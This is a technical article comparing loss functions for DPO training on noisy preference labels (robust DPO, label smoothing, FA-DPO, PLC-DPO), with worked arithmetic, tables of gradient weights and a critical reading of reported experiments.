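{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(−m) − εL(m)]} / (1 − 2ε)

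= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L(m) / (1 − 2ε) = L(m)

Suppose ε is 20% and the margin under the correct label is 2. The ordinary DPO loss with the correct label is then 0.127. The robust loss is −0.540 if the recorded label is correct and 2.794 if it is flipped, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label. On the same noisy labels, ordinary DPO averages 0.527 and the smoothed loss averages 0.767. Smoothing is further from 0.127 because it mixes opposite labels into data that already contains flips.

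The table shows how hard each loss pushes the margin towards the recorded winner when ε is 20%.

| Loss | Margin of −2 | Margin of 0 | Margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Robust DPO | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Robust DPO pushes harder than ordinary DPO even when the label is wrong. It relies on four correct labels outweighing each wrong one across similar pairs. At a true margin of 2, a correct label gives a push of 0.45 and a wrong label gives a push of 1.21 in the opposite direction. The average push is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21, or 0.12, the same as ordinary DPO with correct labels.

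On a single pair, however, the push never drops below 0.33, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even if the label is wrong. A model that can memorise individual pairs could keep lowering the loss this way. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by limiting how large the scores can get. In their theory, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO on clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

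The researchers tested robust DPO on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the true scores. After they flipped 40% of the labels, a GPT-2 model trained with robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. The test conditions were close to ideal, because the researchers chose the flip rate themselves and had already removed pairs with similar scores.

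On HH, where the true flip rate is unknown, they tried four values and found that 10% worked best for robust DPO. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, describes robust DPO and label smoothing as options and leaves the flip rate to the user.

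### Which bad pairs a flip rate describes

A flip rate describes mislabeled pairs well if the errors are random, because each pair has a correct preference that the loss can recover. Pairs with an ill-posed prompt, two bad responses or a near-tie have no correct preference to recover, so correcting for a flip helps no more than reversing the label by hand.

A near-tie would need a flip rate of 50%, at which the robust loss divides by zero. Smoothing at 20% limits the exaggeration but still trains the model toward an 80% preference when the right figure is about 50%. Robust DPO makes the exaggeration worse, since its first update on a near-tie has a weight of 0.83 instead of standard DPO's 0.50.

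Pairs without a direction also make the flip rate easy to overestimate. Suppose reviewers check 200 pairs and find 150 correct labels, 20 wrong ones and 30 pairs with no direction. The flip rate among pairs that have a direction is 20/170, or 12%. A developer who counts all 50 bad pairs as noise would set it to 25%. On a pair with a clear winner, the expected robust loss would then be 1.26L(m) − 0.26L(−m), which has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin m grows. This mistake is easy to make when an estimate combines the defects. *ROPO* (2024), for example, cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference data, counting both incorrect and ambiguous preferences.

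More labels would not distinguish labelling errors from real differences in preference. If 74% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour the more detailed response, two explanations fit equally well. People may prefer that response 90% of the time, with 20% of the labels flipped (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74), or 74% of people may prefer it, with every label correct.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) treats mislabeling and uncertainty as separate kinds of noise. In its model of uncertainty, a label is correct with probability σ(d/ω), where d is the true difference in scores and ω controls the amount of noise. When ω is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The uncertainty model describes near-ties better than a fixed flip rate does, but it still assumes that one response is truly better.

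Ordinary losses such as DPO can provably tolerate either kind of noise if there are enough pairs and the model's internal representations already separate the two kinds of example well. In a test of this result, with Llama 3.1 8B trained on statements about two behaviours, accuracy held up at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The average representations of the two kinds of example were 18.3 apart for the first behaviour and 5.1 apart for the second.

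Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware loss if it is low. The measurement takes little compute, but low separation can also mean that the pairs are near-ties, and a loss that corrects for flipped labels is unsuitable for those. The statements they use are also much simpler than open-ended responses.

### An early negative result for label smoothing

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, found that label smoothing mostly didn't help with flipped labels, though they had expected it to. They trained Zephyr 7B on about 5,200 conversations from Chatbot Arena, using human labels in one version and GPT-4 Turbo's in another. With 25% of the human labels flipped, the model trained with label smoothing scored 6.28 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the ordinary DPO model scored 6.73. With GPT-4 Turbo's labels,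 the scores were 6.31 and 7.01.

This part of the study provides little evidence about robustness, because flips barely affected ordinary DPO. It scored 6.72 with clean human labels and 6.70 with half of them flipped, which left the labels with no information about which response was better. The settings mattered more, since tuning β for both losses on data with 5% flips shrank the gap between them to 7.06 against 7.08.

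UltraFeedback was a fairer test, since DPO's score there fell from 7.23 to 6.40 when half the labels were flipped. Smoothing still scored lower than DPO, with 6.48 against 6.87 at 5% flips and 6.33 against 6.40 at 50%. Cho and colleagues later got a similar result on UltraFeedback without added flips, where smoothing beat DPO in only 3 of 21 comparisons. These results fit the arithmetic above, because smoothing restrains the margin on every pair, including the many with correct labels.

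### A flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary. Their method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), predicts a rate for each pair from three kinds of feature:

- the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths
- the average log-probability the language model gives them and the difference between the two, which the researchers use as a measure of perplexity
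- the average of their DPO scores and the size of the margin

A logistic regression turns these features into a flip rate ε for the pair. With p = σ(m), the loss is

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label, counting both the case where it is correct and the case where it was flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss with a single flip rate, and objected that its average value differs from that of the clean loss. Xu and colleagues prove that the best model under this loss is still the best model under the clean loss, as long as the flip rates are accurate.

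The loss pushes the margin towards the recorded winner with weight

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

| Predicted flip rate | Margin of −2 | Margin of 0 | Margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.23 |

At 20%, a label that contradicts the model by a margin of 2 gets less than three times the weight of one that agrees with it by the same margin, compared with more than seven times in ordinary DPO. At 50%, the pair has no effect on training, which is reasonable for a near-tie. Above 50%, the loss trains the model against the label.

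The method has trouble identifying which labels to reverse, though. Swapping the two responses leaves all the features unchanged, so they can suggest that a pair is error-prone but not which response is better. The loss doesn't identify the better response either. In the earlier example, a 90% preference with 20% flips predicted 74% of the labels, but so does a 10% preference with 80% flips (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The method has to rely on which response the language model learned to prefer early in training. Xu and colleagues therefore train the flip-rate model for a while before using it to guide the language model, and this warm-up improved results considerably.

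In their main test, they removed UltraFeedback pairs with small score gaps and flipped up to 40% of the remaining labels. With 40% flipped, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with FA-DPO picked the preferred response in 70.8% of test pairs, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 54.1% for ROPO, the best of the other methods. Its win rate against the starting model was 69.8%, compared with 64.4% for DPO and 67.1% for label smoothing. Smoothing beat DPO on win rate at every level of flipping in this test, so Devanathan and colleagues' result does not hold in every setting.

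These flips suit FA-DPO unusually well, because a logistic model like its own chose them using the same kinds of feature. To make the match less perfect, the researchers gave FA-DPO only the length features. Even so, its accuracy was higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with 10% (67.2%), which suggests that the simulated errors were easy to predict. Without added flips, FA-DPO had the best accuracy, at 73.1% against 68.2% for DPO, but its win rate was 66.9% against DPO's 67.0%. These results give little evidence that FA-DPO finds the errors real annotators make.

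### How PLC-DPO weighs three explanations

PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method, adds a tie to the two possibilities of a correct and a flipped label. It judges each pair by the language model's own margin, in five steps:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO margin m for every pair in the current batch.
2. Update a running mean μ and a running standard deviation s of the margins, and compute z = (m − μ)/s.
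3. Use z to give the pair a weight for each of the three states.
4. Combine three losses according to these weights.
5. Mix the result with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the correction more influence when one state clearly leads.

Standardizing the margin is necessary because margins grow during training, so a fixed cut-off would change in meaning. With the paper's default settings, the weights are proportional to

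- clean: A exp(z/0.55)
- flipped: B exp(−z/0.55)
- tied: T exp(−|z|/1.15)

where the priors A, B and T express how common each state is before looking at the margin. The method then divides the three numbers by their sum.

Suppose the priors are equal, the running mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A pair with a margin of −0.5 has a z of −2, and a pair with a margin of 0.3 has a z of 0.

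| Standardized margin z | Clean | Flipped | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The clean state uses the ordinary loss, −ln σ(m), and the flipped state uses −ln σ(−m). The tied state uses ln(1 + exp|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero. The final loss is

(1 − γC) × DPO loss + γC × weighted mix of the three losses

C is a confidence that runs from 0, when the three weights are equal, to 1, when one state has all the weight. The correction strength γ is zero for the first 7% of training and later rises to 0.85.

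For the pair with a z of −2, C is 0.99, so the final loss is about 16% ordinary DPO and 84% corrected loss. Ordinary DPO would push the margin towards the recorded winner with a weight of 0.62, whereas PLC-DPO pushes it towards the recorded loser with a weight of 0.22. For the pair with a z of zero, C is zero, so the PLC-DPO loss is the same as the ordinary DPO loss.

With equal priors, the tied state can never outweigh both of the others, because its exponent, −|z|/1.15, is at most zero, while one of the other two exponents is always |z|/0.55, which is at least zero. All three are equal only when z is zero, where the correction is switched off.

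Whether PLC-DPO treats any pair mainly as a tie therefore depends on the prior. If ties have a prior of 50% and the other states 25% each, a tie is the most probable state whenever z is between about −0.26 and 0.26. If the standardized margins are normally distributed, about a fifth of the pairs would fall in that range, however many are actually near-ties. Cho and colleagues treat the prior as a fixed constant and omit it from their table of settings.

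PLC-DPO measures each margin from the running mean, so the tied state is strongest for a pair with an average margin, not for one with a margin of zero. In the example, a margin of zero gives a z of −0.75 and weights of 0.05 for clean, 0.83 for flipped and 0.11 for tied. Training has not moved the model towards either response, yet PLC-DPO treats the label as wrong. A prior that favours the clean state would reduce this effect.

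### What the experiments found

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO and five other methods on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. They used a Skywork reward model to compare each method's responses with those of a model trained on the same data with ordinary DPO, so a score of 50 means no improvement. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5, and the next-best method, rDPO, averaged 55.5.

| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO |
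|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 |

ROPO combines a noise-aware loss with filtering. Dr.DPO, which adjusts for how reliable each pair seems, averaged 50.3. γ-PO, which sets a different target margin for each pair, averaged 49.7. RE-PO, which estimates whether each label is correct or reversed, averaged 49.2. rDPO usually means robust DPO, but the paper's baseline list cites a study of response length for it, so it may be a different loss.

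PLC-DPO's lead comes from two of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback it is only 1.1 points ahead of ROPO. Its largest gain over DPO is on HH-Golden, which replaces HH's chosen responses with better ones and so probably contains few wrong labels. Correcting wrong labels is therefore unlikely to explain much of that gain. The method may also help by changing how strongly easy pairs affect training.

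Deliberately adding label errors gives a clearer test. On clean Nectar data, PLC-DPO matched ordinary DPO. With 30% of the Nectar labels flipped, PLC-DPO scored 72.3 and ROPO scored 69.3. On ORPO-mix with the same share flipped, PLC-DPO scored 69.5 and ROPO scored 68.7.

The researchers also replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had exactly equal scores, and picked the winner of each at random. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% without these ties to 68.5% with 30% ties, while RE-PO reached 51.6%.

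However, PLC-DPO does not seem to achieve this by recognising ties. The researchers used a model trained on clean data to weight each pair in the 30% set as clean, flipped or tied. The average tied weight was 0.094 for the added ties and 0.084 for the other pairs. The flipped weight differed more, at 0.194 for the added ties and 0.127 for the other pairs, and the clean weight for the added ties was still 0.711. PLC-DPO may tolerate random labels mainly because the clean and flipped losses partly cancel. In one experiment, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate from 59.0 to 57.6, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6.

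The difference is equally small with human votes. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs with unanimous annotators, 0.090 for pairs on which they disagreed, and 0.100 for pairs that most often received a tie vote. The order is sensible, and with more than 10,000 pairs it is unlikely to be chance. But the averages are too close to diagnose an individual pair from its tie weight, which also rises when annotators disagree.

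### When a model judges its own training data

PLC-DPO uses the language model's margins to determine which labels to treat as correct, and then trains the same model on the results. An early mistake could therefore reinforce itself. For example, if the model has learned a bias towards long responses from the labels, PLC-DPO may reverse correct labels that favour short responses, which strengthens the bias.

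As a safeguard, Cho and colleagues run ordinary DPO alone at first, then introduce the correction gradually. The first 20% of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. They also treat the three weights as fixed during each update, so the model can't lower its loss by changing how it classifies a pair.

To test for self-confirmation, they flipped 20% of the labels at random. The flipped weight averaged 0.473 for these pairs and 0.197 for the rest, and separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.731. Extending the first stage from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.734, which suggests that early mistakes had not built up. On 8,000 clean pairs kept out of training, the flipped weight predicted where a Skywork reward model disagreed with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779. This is useful outside evidence, but the same reward model was used to judge the main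 benchmarks and could share a bias, such as one toward longer responses.

Random flips are also the easiest errors to notice. In another test, the researchers flipped the labels of pairs they call hard. With 5% of labels flipped, the average flipped weight was 0.074 for the flipped pairs and 0.275 for the others, so the method rated the unchanged labels as more likely to be wrong. The AUROC was 0.293, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.493 with 20% flips and 0.592 with 30%. Some of the unchanged labels were probably wrong to begin with, but the weights may still reveal little about errors on hard pairs.

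None of these tests used errors with a common cause, such as a preference for longer answers. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the language model and its reference model share systematic errors.

### Repairs that a loss cannot make

A loss can only change how the model trains on the existing text. PLC-DPO's tied state, which treats two bad responses like two good ones, can hold the margin near zero, but it can't supply the good answer that a both-bad pair lacks or the material missing from an ill-posed prompt.

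Low-quality text can do harm even when the preference labels are correct. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr.DPO, added low-quality reviews to the supervised fine-tuning data and left the DPO pairs unchanged. The resulting model earned clearly lower rewards until DPO had moved it far from its starting point.

Training against an explicit reward model doesn't remove the need for good data either. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the language model to match the differences between a reward model's scores instead of the labels. The reward model still has to learn from preference data that may be noisy, and the paper adds a pessimistic version of the method to allow for uncertainty about which reward model is right.

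Even an accurate estimate that a label is wrong doesn't identify the cause. RE-PO lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and careless or hostile labeling. Better instructions could prevent some of these errors in the next batch of data, but if the loss corrects them unnoticed, the developer has no reason to look for the cause. Cho and colleagues warn against treating PLC-DPO's weights as an audit of the dataset. The weights could still help select pairs for an audit in which people read a sample of those with high flipped or tied weights and a random sample of the rest.
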